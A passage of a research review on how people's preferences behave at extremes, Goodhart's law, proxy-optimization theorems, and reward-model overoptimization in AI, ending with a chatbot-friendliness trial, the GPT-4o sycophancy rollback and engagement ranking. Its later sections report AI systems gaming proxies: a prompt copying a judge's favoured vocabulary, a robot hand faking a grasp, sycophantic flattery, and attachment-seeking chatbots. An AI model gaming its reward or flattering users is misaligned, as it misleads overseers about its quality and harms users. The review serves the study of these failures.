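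The participants chose between memories, not between descriptions of 60 and 90 seconds of pain, so the study does not show that people want more pain when they can see the amounts. The result is still a problem for anyone trying to act on people's preferences. In *More pain or less?*, Broome (1996) asks whether a doctor should prolong a painful procedure so that the patient will remember it as less bad.

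### Longer lives that people would not choose

Some people would rather live in very poor health for a limited time than for longer. Their preference is single-peaked, like the preferences for free time described earlier. Researchers call the point at which further years become unwelcome the maximal endurable time.

Stalmeier, Bezembinder and Wakker (1997), in *Preference Reversals*, found that this peak can disappear when the question changes. In one experiment, 61 high-school students imagined living with a migraine five days a week for either 10 or 20 years. When asked to choose, 37 preferred 10 years. The students also said how many years in good health they would value as much as each period. Of the 37 who had chosen 10 years, 27 gave 20 years a higher value.

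Suppose someone values each of the first 10 years with migraine as much as 0.4 healthy years, and each year after that reduces the total by 0.2. Ten years with migraine are then worth 4 healthy years, and 20 are worth only 2. But a typical answer was 4 healthy years for 10 years with migraine and 8 for 20. People seem to have chosen a proportion, such as 40%, and applied it to any number of years. One participant said, "One should take proportions here, shouldn't one?"

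Other experiments asked about 25 or 50 years with advanced breast cancer, and about slightly less frequent migraines. Across all the experiments, 79 of the 103 people who preferred the shorter life gave the longer one a higher value. The participants were young people imagining illnesses, and 50 years with advanced breast cancer is not realistic. But they were not simply confused about which life they preferred, since in the first cancer experiment all but one of the women who had chosen the shorter life chose it again at the end.

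Most reversals also persisted after the researchers explained the inconsistency to the 27 migraine students. Twenty-one declined to change anything. The other six revised the number of healthy years, but only four of them became consistent, and all 27 kept their choice of the shorter life. Stalmeier and colleagues conclude that choices are the better guide here. That seems right, since people who answered with a rule of proportions would show no peak even if their preferences had one.

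A hidden peak is a serious problem for health scores like those in the previous section, because they come from similar questions. A researcher who had only the answers about equivalent healthy years would conclude that more life with constant migraines is always better, even though many of the same people would refuse the extra years.

### Constructed or discovered?

Researchers disagree about what reversals imply about preferences in general. In *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic argues that people often construct a preference when asked, rather than recalling one they already have. The question affects which features they notice and what number they start from. His account explains why people give different answers to equivalent questions, and why some defend both answers after they see the conflict.

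Plott proposed the opposite view in 1996, which he called the discovered preference hypothesis. He argued that people have consistent preferences but need practice, feedback and real consequences to discover them. Their first answers in a laboratory may be impulsive. On this view, reversals come from inexperience and should fade as people learn.

Markets provide some of the best evidence for Plott's view. Cox and Grether (1996), in *The Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, had people price bets in repeated auctions, and Collins and James (2015) credit the auctions with reducing reversals. Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu ran the money pump on people whose preferences reversed, and most of them stopped reversing after losing money a few times.

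Incentives may also help more than Grether and Plott's results suggested. Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz, in *Preference Reversals*, reanalysed existing experiments and found that paying people in a way that rewards honest answers brought their choices and prices closer together. With such payments, a model of stable preferences plus random errors fitted the data as well as any model could. *The "Play-Out" Effect and Preference Reversals* (2012), by the same researchers, adds that whether people play the bets also matters, even when they are not paid.

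But people can become consistent without learning anything about what they want. Someone who keeps losing money to a trader has a reason to make their answers agree, regardless of which answer was closer to what they wanted. In 2003 Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden reported that people in repeated auctions tended to move their bids toward the latest market price. If the price had been different, they might have settled on a different value.

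Mellers, Weber and colleagues take a position between these two in *Utility invariance despite labile preferences*, a study of choices and ratings of apartments. They argue that the value people place on each feature can stay the same while the weight they give it, or their way of combining features, changes with the task. This fits the reversals with bets, where people can weigh the prize more heavily in one task than in the other, but not the migraine results. The two lives there differ only in length, so changing the weight on length can't reverse the preference between 10 and 20 years as long as that weight stays positive.

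Both main views are probably right, but about different preferences. People who often buy ice cream can learn how much they enjoy a given amount, and their later answers may well reflect a preference that was there all along. Few people have had to put a price on 20,000 birds, and nobody finds out afterwards whether they paid the right amount. A fair test would start groups of people with different questions or prices, give them all the same practice, and see whether they end up with the same values. If they do, they have probably discovered a preference they already had, whereas a lasting difference would mean that the starting point has helped to create the preference.

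### Amounts nobody has experienced

If people discover their preferences through experience, they may have a true preference curve that extends to a thousand times an ordinary income or 500 years of life, but nobody has had the practice needed to find it. People would have to live at those levels, notice what they liked, and have the chance to change their minds. Better surveys could not replace that experience. Moving toward an extreme gradually would reveal something about the curve, because each step would provide some of the missing experience.

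If preferences are constructed, there may be no single curve at such amounts. Experience might not reveal one either, because how people reached an amount could shape what they wanted. Someone who became rich in small steps might value the last million differently from someone who received all the money at once, and neither would be mistaken. A formula could still assign a number to every amount, but far from ordinary experience that number would partly depend on how researchers asked the question.

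The migraine example shows how large that influence can be. The students' rule of proportions and the example's single-peaked curve give exactly the same value for 10 years with migraine. If we extend both to 100 years, the rule gives a value of 40 healthy years, while the curve gives −14, which is worse than dying at once.

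## Why does a measure fitted to ordinary cases fail when it is maximized?

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical patterns tend to break down when policymakers try to use them for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but Goodhart's law can also apply to a measure of what people want.

### Four kinds of failure

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four possible causes of the pattern that Goodhart's law describes. Suppose a government judges its policies by people's average answer to a happiness question.

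Regressional failure comes from luck. The policy with the best survey result probably benefited from sampling error, so its real effect will be smaller than the measured one. In extremal failure, a rule that worked at ordinary incomes is applied to enormous ones, where it may not work. In causal failure, the government changes the answers without making anyone happier, for example by asking the question in a sunnier month. In adversarial failure, other people distort the measure to serve their own aims, as when local officials press residents to answer 10.

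The shape of preferences matters most for extremal failure, which has two forms. In one, the true relationship is the same everywhere, but the fitted formula is too simple to match it. The three income curves in the first section showed this for a single good. In the other, the relationship itself changes beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low at speeds it was not built for.

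A measure can also fail among ordinary cases. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a scorer that rewards long answers without properly checking that they are correct. That scorer already overrates some ordinary answers, and optimization makes such answers more common.

### A 2% error

Suppose that a person has ten hours a week to divide between friends and exercise. With x hours for friends and y for exercise, the true value of the week is

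ln(1 + x) + ln(1 + y), where x + y = 10

The best week has five hours of each and is worth 3.58. At that point an extra hour of either adds about 1/6. A researcher who has only seen people near the even split fits a straight line, with the right slope for exercise but a slope for friends that is 2% too high:

score = 3.58 + [1.02(x − 5) + (y − 5)]/6

Every hour moved from exercise to friends raises this score by 0.003. An optimizer will therefore move as many hours as it can.

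| Hours allowed for friends | Choice (friends, exercise) | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 only | (5, 5) | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| 4 to 6 | (6, 4) | 3.59 | 3.56 |
| 2 to 8 | (8, 2) | 3.59 | 3.30 |
| 0 to 10 | (10, 0) | 3.60 | 2.40 |

Between four and six hours, the score is off by at most about 0.03, so an ordinary accuracy test would show little error. At ten hours, it is off by 1.20. The optimizer can move five times as far in the last row as in the second, but the loss is 42 times as large.

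The size of the 2% error hardly matters. An error of 0.01% would lead to the same choice, because the error only determines which activity the optimizer favors. The optimizer gives that activity all ten hours because the fitted measure is a straight line, so each hour moved to it raises the score by the same amount. This is harmful because the true value has diminishing returns. If true value were also a straight line, with equal weights, every split would be equally good and spending all ten hours with friends would lose nothing. If the researcher had instead used the right curve but still overweighted friends by 2%, the optimizer would choose 5.06 hours for friends and lose only 0.0001.

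The harm can also come after an initial improvement. Someone who starts with two hours for friends and eight for exercise has a week worth 3.30. As the optimizer moves hours to friends, the true value rises to 3.58 at the even split, falls back to 3.30 when friends get eight hours, and ends at 2.40 when they get all ten. A check halfway through would suggest that the measure was working well.

The loss at the end point depends on the shape of the curve near zero. In this example the person loses a third of the value. If the true value were ln x + ln y, the even split would still be best and small departures from it would still do little harm, but giving up exercise entirely would be infinitely bad.

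That difference bears on a well-known argument about AI. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) traces it to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who described human value as "fragile" in 2009. According to the argument, if we slightly change an accurate description of human values and optimize the world for the changed version, the result will be worthless by the original values. Diminishing returns alone support only a weaker claim, that a small error can do a lot of harm. The stronger claim also requires that having almost none of some good is terrible. Data on these extremes are scarce too. Layard and colleagues left out the poorest 5% of their observations, and the evidence on the worst states of health is weak.

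### When the measure leaves something out

The linear score at least counted both goods. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, studied proxies that leave some goods out altogether. In their model a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a robot maximizes a proxy that depends on only some of them. They make four main assumptions:

- The person's utility rises with every attribute, and the proxy rises with every attribute it includes.
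- Every attribute uses up resources, and resources are limited.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible level.
- The robot eventually pushes the proxy as high as resources allow.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest level. Suppose some omitted attribute were still above that level. The robot could lower it a little without affecting the proxy, and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy does count. This would raise the proxy, so the world could not yet have reached its final state.

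Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best outcome is 5 of each, for a utility of 20. Suppose none can fall below zero and the system starts with 1 each of revenue and engagement and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a utility of 16. If the system maximizes a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement, utility can rise to 20 at first, but it ends at 14.1, with no diversity or well-being.

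A second theorem shows that optimizing any incomplete proxy drives utility below any chosen level if two conditions hold. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction eventually leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than any given level of utility. The second is that some attribute the proxy omits can fall low enough.

Diminishing returns are one way to meet the condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as

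(∂U/∂s) / (∂C/∂s)

where s is the amount of the attribute, U is utility and C is the use of resources. It is roughly the utility gained per unit of resources spent on that attribute. The condition holds if sensitivity never rises with s and eventually falls to zero, the attributes add separately to utility and to cost, and the cost of an extra unit never becomes negligible. Sensitivity can fall because people care less about each further unit or because each further unit costs more. In the content example utility is a plain sum, so the diminishing returns come entirely from the cost.

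The assumption about resources is the most open to doubt. It implies that neglecting one good always leaves more for the others, but goods often support each other. A robot that maximized people's earnings would have some reason to keep them healthy even if its proxy ignored health. It would lose that reason if it found a way to raise earnings without healthy workers.

### When is maximizing a proxy harmful?

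The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, argues that the condition in the second theorem is both too weak and too strong. He uses an example with two features, happiness x and beauty y. Neither can be negative, utility is x + y, and resources require that

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

The best state has about 3.32 each of happiness (x) and beauty (y), for a utility of 6.64. Maximizing a proxy that counts only happiness leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a utility of 4.25. That is worse than a starting point of (3, 3), which has a utility of 6, but slightly better than a starting point of (2, 2), which has a utility of 4. The condition holds in both cases, so it is too weak to determine whether maximizing the proxy will leave people worse off than they are now. The theorem predicts harm only if the minimum for beauty is also low enough.

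The condition is too strong because it fails whenever there is a limit to how bad things can get. If we compress the utility function to fit between 0 and 1 without changing the order of outcomes, maximizing the proxy still leads to the same disappointing state, but the theorem no longer applies.

Neth proposes two other conditions. Under "Minimal Balance", every best state keeps at least one omitted feature above its minimum, so maximizing the proxy cannot lead to a best state. Under "Actual Balance", some omitted feature is now above its minimum, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one, so maximizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. In the example, Actual Balance holds at (3, 3) but not at (2, 2).

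Actual Balance is the more useful condition because it concerns something people can judge. Most people would probably agree that a world without friendship would be worse than the present one, however wealthy it was. The condition requires only a ranking of outcomes, so it avoids disputes about whether the steps on happiness scales are equal.

Neth's argument, like the theorems it builds on, concerns only where the process ends, not how long it takes, and a limited optimizer may never get that far. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a related result, Goldilocks' Law. In its model, a sufficiently capable optimizer causes a catastrophe if its proxy carries only a modest amount of information about the true goal, but an optimizer with the right limit on its capabilities can improve on the present using a proxy with just as little information.

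Limiting the optimizer's movement helps for the same reason. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a robot does no harm if it keeps every omitted attribute constant and the proxy correctly values the others. If people also keep replacing the proxy so that it always covers the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, the process converges on the best state. Neth objects that this requires measuring every attribute at some point, and anyone who could do that would hardly need a proxy. He suggests instead stopping whenever things get worse, which needs less information but fails if the damage is delayed or hard to see.

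### Rare large errors

In regressional failure, the measure equals true value plus random error. How often very large errors occur determines whether choosing options with high scores still favours options with high value.

An error is light-tailed if extreme sizes become rare very quickly, as they do on a bell curve, and heavy-tailed if they become rare only slowly. Suppose the true value of the options follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and two measures estimate it with errors that are independent of the true value. The noisy measure has a bell-curve error, also with standard deviation 1. The glitchy measure is exactly right 99% of the time, and otherwise it overstates the value by an amount that exceeds z with probability 1/z², for any z above 1.

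| Options kept | Average true value, noisy measure | Average true value, glitchy measure |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 10 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Top 1 in 100 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Top 1 in a million | 3.5 | 0.02 |

The glitchy measure is better than the noisy one under mild selection but nearly useless under strong selection, because almost every option with an enormous score has a glitch rather than an enormous value. With the noisy measure, extreme errors are as rare as extreme values, so the top-scoring options tend to have a good deal of both value and error.

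*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this contrast is general. If the error is independent of true value and heavy-tailed, and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail, increasing selection brings the average true value back to what it was without selection. If the error is independent and its tail is lighter than any exponential curve, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit as selection increases. Despite the paper's title, the first result describes wasted effort rather than damage.

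When value has a ceiling, whether strong selection fails can depend entirely on how the measure's errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analysed goals whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the error follows an exponential curve and averages 0.05, the average value of the selected options rises to 0.95 and stays there, however strong the selection. If the error follows a power law, a heavy-tailed pattern in which extreme errors are much more common, the average rises at first and then falls back to 0.5, the average without any selection.

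El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough rule for cases where the goal has a ceiling and the measure's errors follow a power law. If the measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, selecting less than about the top half is unsafe. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures do not apply to every heavy-tailed error. When the goal also followed a power law but had a lighter tail than the error, El-Mhamdi and Hoang found that selection became counterproductive only when it was as strict as around one in four million. When the goal had the heavier tail, the measure remained excellent.

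### When errors and value are connected

All of these results assume that the size of the error is unrelated to the true value. This assumption is doubtful for measures of what people want, because an unusual outcome may be both harder to judge and worse than an ordinary one.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the true value can fall without limit as selection for a high measured value gets stronger. In their example, the measure's error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but very large errors are more common when the true value is very low. Strong selection favors outcomes with large errors, and most of those outcomes are among the worst.

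Making a measure more accurate can make the results of maximizing it worse. Kwa and colleagues consider a measure that is exactly right about very good and very bad options and has a bell-curve error only for ordinary ones, those within one standard deviation of the average. Strong selection on this measure picks almost nothing but ordinary options, because an error large enough to give one of them a very high score is far more common than a truly outstanding option. Kwa and colleagues state that the average true value of the selected options goes to 0. It should go to 1, the top of the ordinary range, because the best ordinary options need the least luck to score highly. Either way the gains stop, whereas they would continue without limit if the measure had the same error for every option.

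Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied two ways true value and error can be related. When both followed bell curves and true value varied more than the error, selecting for higher scores kept raising true value, even though the correlation between score and value among the top options fell to zero. They call this case benign, and it shows that a vanishing correlation among the highest scorers is not in itself a sign of harm. In the other case, the largest errors occurred with the lowest true values, and selection drove true value down to its minimum. Value fell faster in this case when the error had a lighter tail, unlike when value and error are independent.

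Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, which score AI systems' answers, and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed. If the errors were also independent of value, stronger optimization should keep helping, but in experiments described in the next section it eventually hurt. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is a connection between error and value.

Goodhart's law therefore does not mean that more optimization is always worse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point too, and concludes that people need to test a measure under the pressures it will actually face. A correlation among ordinary cases may not hold among the highest scorers.

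### Which findings about people matter

Of the findings in earlier sections, diminishing returns have the best evidence, and they are what makes the lopsided choice harmful in the example with two goods. But most of that evidence concerns income, and money can buy many different goods. Someone who becomes ten times richer need not give up friends or exercise. The example and the theorems require people to lose one good in exchange for another, and surveys seldom include people with an enormous amount of one good and almost none of the rest. Such a life would probably be bad, but we believe so mainly from common sense, not from the measured curves. (Rabin's theorem adds a warning about measuring the curves from small choices, since these can imply absurd large ones.)

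A peak can make a measure fail even when maximizing it sacrifices nothing else. In the earlier coffee example, a straight line through the values for zero cups and one cup gives five cups a value of about 37, but their true value is −3.5. But many real peaks come from side effects or lack of time. A powerful optimizer might remove the side effect or provide more time, and data from ordinary life cannot show where the peak would then be.

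Thresholds fall under Manheim and Garrabrant's second form of extremal failure. A household might gladly sell its tenth, ninth and eighth litres of water for a little over $1 each but refuse to sell its fifth, and nothing in the earlier sales would predict the refusal. The evidence for thresholds is weaker than the evidence for diminishing returns, because some apparent thresholds come from how researchers asked the question or divided the data. The omitted-attribute theorems assume that utility is continuous, so they do not cover sudden jumps.

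Adaptation creates a different kind of problem, because the optimizer can change the people it serves. If it scores immediate reactions, it will supply a stream of novelties rather than one lasting improvement, since people react most strongly to change. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a similar problem with a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift toward whatever the system has already shown. The measure underestimated the drift. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the user's true satisfaction. Yet the version that scored highest on the measure gave a true satisfaction of 986, when the best available was 56,539.

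That gap partly reflects the formula for satisfaction. A single near-perfect recommendation could add as much as 100,000, more than the best version's total over 100 rounds, so a few lucky matches could decide the result. The measure also misjudged adaptation badly, giving the user's original taste ten times too much weight. The simulation shows that misjudging adaptation can ruin a measure that correlates well with the goal, but not that it usually does. Studies of real people find that adaptation is often partial and varies from one event to another.

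This section assumes that there is a true value the measure can get wrong, and preference reversals challenge that assumption. If people construct some preferences when asked, two methods of asking can produce equally sincere answers that agree at ordinary amounts and conflict at large ones, as the two ways of valuing years with migraine did. A strong optimizer relying on one method's answers would push outcomes to the amounts where the methods disagree most. Neth's conditions are less vulnerable to this problem than the other results because they assume less. Minimal Balance requires only a best state and Actual Balance requires only a comparison with the present, though a reversal can change even a simple ranking.

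Psychology has least to offer on the tails. Results there depend on how often a measure is hugely wrong, and studies of typical people doing typical things rarely capture such errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also ask whether human values are lopsided, with the worst outcomes much further from ordinary life than the best. The finding that losses weigh about twice as much as gains doesn't answer this, because it comes mostly from modest stakes. Ratings of extreme pain don't either, because they are capped by the top of the scale.

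## What happens when AI systems are optimized for human approval?

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer, so AI developers often train their systems on human judgements. People read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model that can score any answer, then adjust the AI system so that its answers score higher. OpenAI treats this score as a proxy for qualities such as helpfulness and accuracy, which take people a lot of work to check.

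The usual formula for turning choices into scores is

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + e^(−(a − b)))

where a and b are the scores of answers A and B. If 73% of people choose A, it scores one point more than B, and if 95% do, it scores about three points more. The formula treats agreement as though it were strength of preference. An answer that almost everyone finds slightly better can therefore gain a bigger lead than one that a smaller majority finds far better.

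Developers maximize the score in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the system writes n answers and returns the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the system itself so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Researchers measure how far either method has moved the system from its original behaviour using KL divergence, written K here. For best-of-n, K is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 6 for a thousand answers and 10 for 60,000.

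### The score rises while quality falls

The classic measurements of what happens next come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels for all the comparisons they needed would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy models on its choices, optimized AI answers against each proxy, and checked the results with the gold model.

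The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. If d is the square root of K, the gold score follows these formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here R is the gain in gold score over the original system, α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how fast the gains shrink. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls back to the original system's level at twice that distance.

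The peak in the best-of-n formula is real, because the gold score also fell in the data. This needed checking because the formula is a quadratic, and fitting a quadratic can produce a peak that isn't in the data, as the section on ideal amounts explained. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

Larger proxies and more training comparisons both led to better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

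Independent bell-curve errors, like those in the previous section's noisy measure, cannot explain the fall, because they slow the gains without reversing them. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal failure. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

### What later studies have added

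The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same pattern across training methods and model sizes. But an imperfect proxy does not always produce it. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes 2025 work by Khalaf and colleagues in which true quality could also improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

Proxy failures can also happen without retraining the AI system. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports that a revised prompt raised the share of one system's explanations that passed an AI judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had copied vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before.

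Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how much extra data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(ln M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons. Once K exceeds ln M, the comparisons contain too little information to support further gains. Doubling the gain from that point means raising M to the fourth power, so a thousand relevant comparisons would have to become a trillion.

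Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, again using a gold model in place of people. The rule fitted the peak gold scores closely, although ln M without the square root fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. Their proof sets an upper limit on the gain but does not predict a fall. It also assumes that answer quality follows a bell curve, so there is always a better answer. If quality has a ceiling, the gains could stop sooner.

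A more accurate reward model can be worse to train against. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained AI judges to compare stories. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict, and others answered immediately. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often on a fixed set of human-written stories. But AI writers trained with the immediate judges got higher ratings from the gold model in seven of eight matched comparisons.

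In one run with a reasoning judge, the writer's gold rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501. A writer trained with an off-the-shelf reasoning judge was rated 542 by that stage. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. A limited check with another AI judge was inconclusive.

Developers can respond by collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model as the system changes. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same amount of optimization into k rounds adds βd ln k to the final gold score, so each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount. They had not tested the calculation's assumption that α and β stay the same in every round.

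### What a gold model leaves out

Experiments with gold models can show that a proxy fails to predict the gold model's choices, but not whether people's own choices reflect what they want. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work. One of their examples is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. The people watching approved of it, so a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would have given the hand a high score.

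People can also see exactly what they are getting, approve of it, and feel differently a month later. Researchers can't detect that change with a gold model, so they have to study people.

### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) measured how people respond to different amounts of one appealing quality, relationship-seeking. A relationship-seeking chatbot jokes, expresses emotions, claims to have had experiences of its own, and acts as if it cares about the user.

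They controlled this behaviour with a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity. Adding more of it made the chatbot friendlier, and subtracting it made the chatbot colder. They used five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. In tests, asking the chatbot to change its manner hardly altered the vector's effect but easily overrode written instructions.

The trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, who talked to the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. It randomly assigned each person's dose, their topic (personal matters or UK politics), and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. After each conversation, people rated the chatbot from 0 to 100.

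People liked the chatbot most at a friendliness dose of 0.5 and liked the friendliest version less, so there seems to be a best amount of friendliness. With only five doses, the exact best dose could be anywhere between 0 and 1.

The table compares the two friendlier doses with the two colder ones, averaged over the month where people answered repeatedly.

| Measure, from 0 to 100 | Friendlier minus colder |
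|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Feeling that the chatbot understands them | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

Friendlier chatbots' advantage over colder ones in engagement ratings shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. The friendlier chatbots' ratings fell by 0.17 points a session, while the colder ones' rose by 0.19. If both trends continued, the advantage would disappear after about twelve more sessions, but this is an extrapolation. Helpfulness ratings for the two groups stayed about equal throughout.

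Over the month, people grew more attached to the chatbots even as they found them less appealing. Their sadness when each week's conversations ended rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and slightly faster with the friendlier chatbots. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. They also felt less and less understood by the chatbot.

Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a split between wanting and liking. They found that 23% of participants wanted the chatbot more over time while liking it less. That figure includes everyone whose trends went in those directions, however slightly, so some of them may hardly have changed. The comparison between randomized groups is better evidence. For every 23 people who used a friendlier chatbot instead of a colder one, about one more person showed this pattern.

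People felt a little better right after talking to a friendlier chatbot, but this benefit faded. After a month, their emotional and social health was no different from that of people who had used a colder one.

### How far did first impressions mislead?

Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, which developers typically use for training, systematically overestimate people's long-term approval of relationship-seeking. The trial partly supports this, since the friendlier chatbots' advantage shrank over time but did not reverse. After twenty sessions people still found them more engaging, so a developer who cared only about engagement would have chosen them on the last day as well as the first. The argument against choosing them is that attachment grew without any gain in helpfulness or health.

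Conversation topic led to a clearer reversal. In the first session, people found personal conversations 2.6 points more engaging than political ones, but this advantage shrank by 0.22 points a session. On that trend, political conversations became more engaging than personal ones after about 13 sessions. Over the month, people also rated personal conversations 4.3 points less helpful than political ones.

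Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 existing AI models for relationship-seeking. Scores rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale from 2023 to 2025, and the median model released in 2025 matched a dose of about 0.3. We would expect this if training on first impressions moves models toward the most appealing dose, but we cannot tell from the scores why models became more relationship-seeking.

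The trial tested only one model, Llama-3.1-70B, which is much smaller than the leading systems. The sessions were short, and the researchers paid people to return, so we do not know who would have kept using the chatbot by choice. Nearly all the outcomes are self-reports. To test behaviour, the researchers let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end. 44% did, but the friendlier chatbots did not receive significantly more goodbyes than the colder ones.

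The steering vector also increased sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The model's score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, so people may have disliked the highest dose because of the sycophancy rather than the friendliness. No model in the trial learned from people's ratings, so the results show how people respond to each dose but not what training on those ratings would have produced.

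### Two failures that look alike

Approval training can fail in one way when people like more of something only up to a point, and in another when their response to it fades over time. In this invented example, people rate a chatbot at five levels of friendliness. The reward model is a straight line fitted to their first ratings of the four lowest levels, and the developer uses it to choose among all five.

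| Friendliness | First rating | Reward model's score | Rating after a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 55 | 55 | 59 |
| −0.5 | 60 | 60 | 62 |
| 0 | 65 | 64 | 65 |
| 0.5 | 68 | 69 | 64 |
| 1 | 62 | 73 | 56 |

The reward model scores level 1 highest, but people like level 1 less than level 0 even when they first encounter it. This is an error in the reward model, which the developer could correct by collecting ratings at level 1 and fitting a better curve.

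A reward model that predicted every first rating perfectly would score level 0.5 highest, but after a month people are happiest with level 0. Collecting more first ratings would not reveal this mistake, because the model already predicts them, so the developer would have to ask people again later. Unlike a peak, which causes trouble only if the reward model misses it, a fading response can cause trouble even if the model predicts every first rating correctly.

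Either failure can produce the same behaviour. For example, if training makes a chatbot's answers longer and longer, the reward model may be rewarding length beyond the point that people like. Or people may choose the longer of two answers when comparing them side by side, but find long answers tiresome in daily use. Researchers can test this by showing the optimized answers to the people whose judgements trained the reward model. If those people dislike the answers, the reward model has scored them too highly. If they approve, any remaining problem lies in using their immediate approval as the goal.

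### A chatbot that agreed too much

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

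Tests before the release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks did not include a specific test for sycophancy. The company relied on the positive results and later admitted that this was the wrong decision.

The users in the trial liked the update, so the problem seems to lie more in making approval the goal than in failing to predict it. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback" and too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This explanation is consistent with the fading appeal in the UK trial.

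But the case is weak evidence about the shape of preferences. OpenAI changed several things at once, gives no figures for their separate effects, and calls its explanation an early assessment. We also cannot tell whether the same users liked the flattery at first and then tired of it, or whether different users disliked it from the start.

### What people click and what they say they want

Social media companies usually rank posts by predicting what people will do, such as like, reply or linger. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of ranking with what people say they want to see.

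In February 2023, researchers collected the first ten posts that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users in the United States, and the ten most recent posts from accounts each user followed. The users then said whether they wanted to see posts like each one. Comparing the two sets helps separate the effect of the algorithm from users' decisions about whom to follow.

Overall, people valued the algorithm's posts slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they valued its political posts less, by 0.18. The algorithm's political posts expressed much more anger, and its selection left people feeling worse about their political opponents. Yet Twitter had found in its own experiments that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Predicting engagement more accurately would not remove this conflict, because the algorithm would still choose posts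 for engagement.

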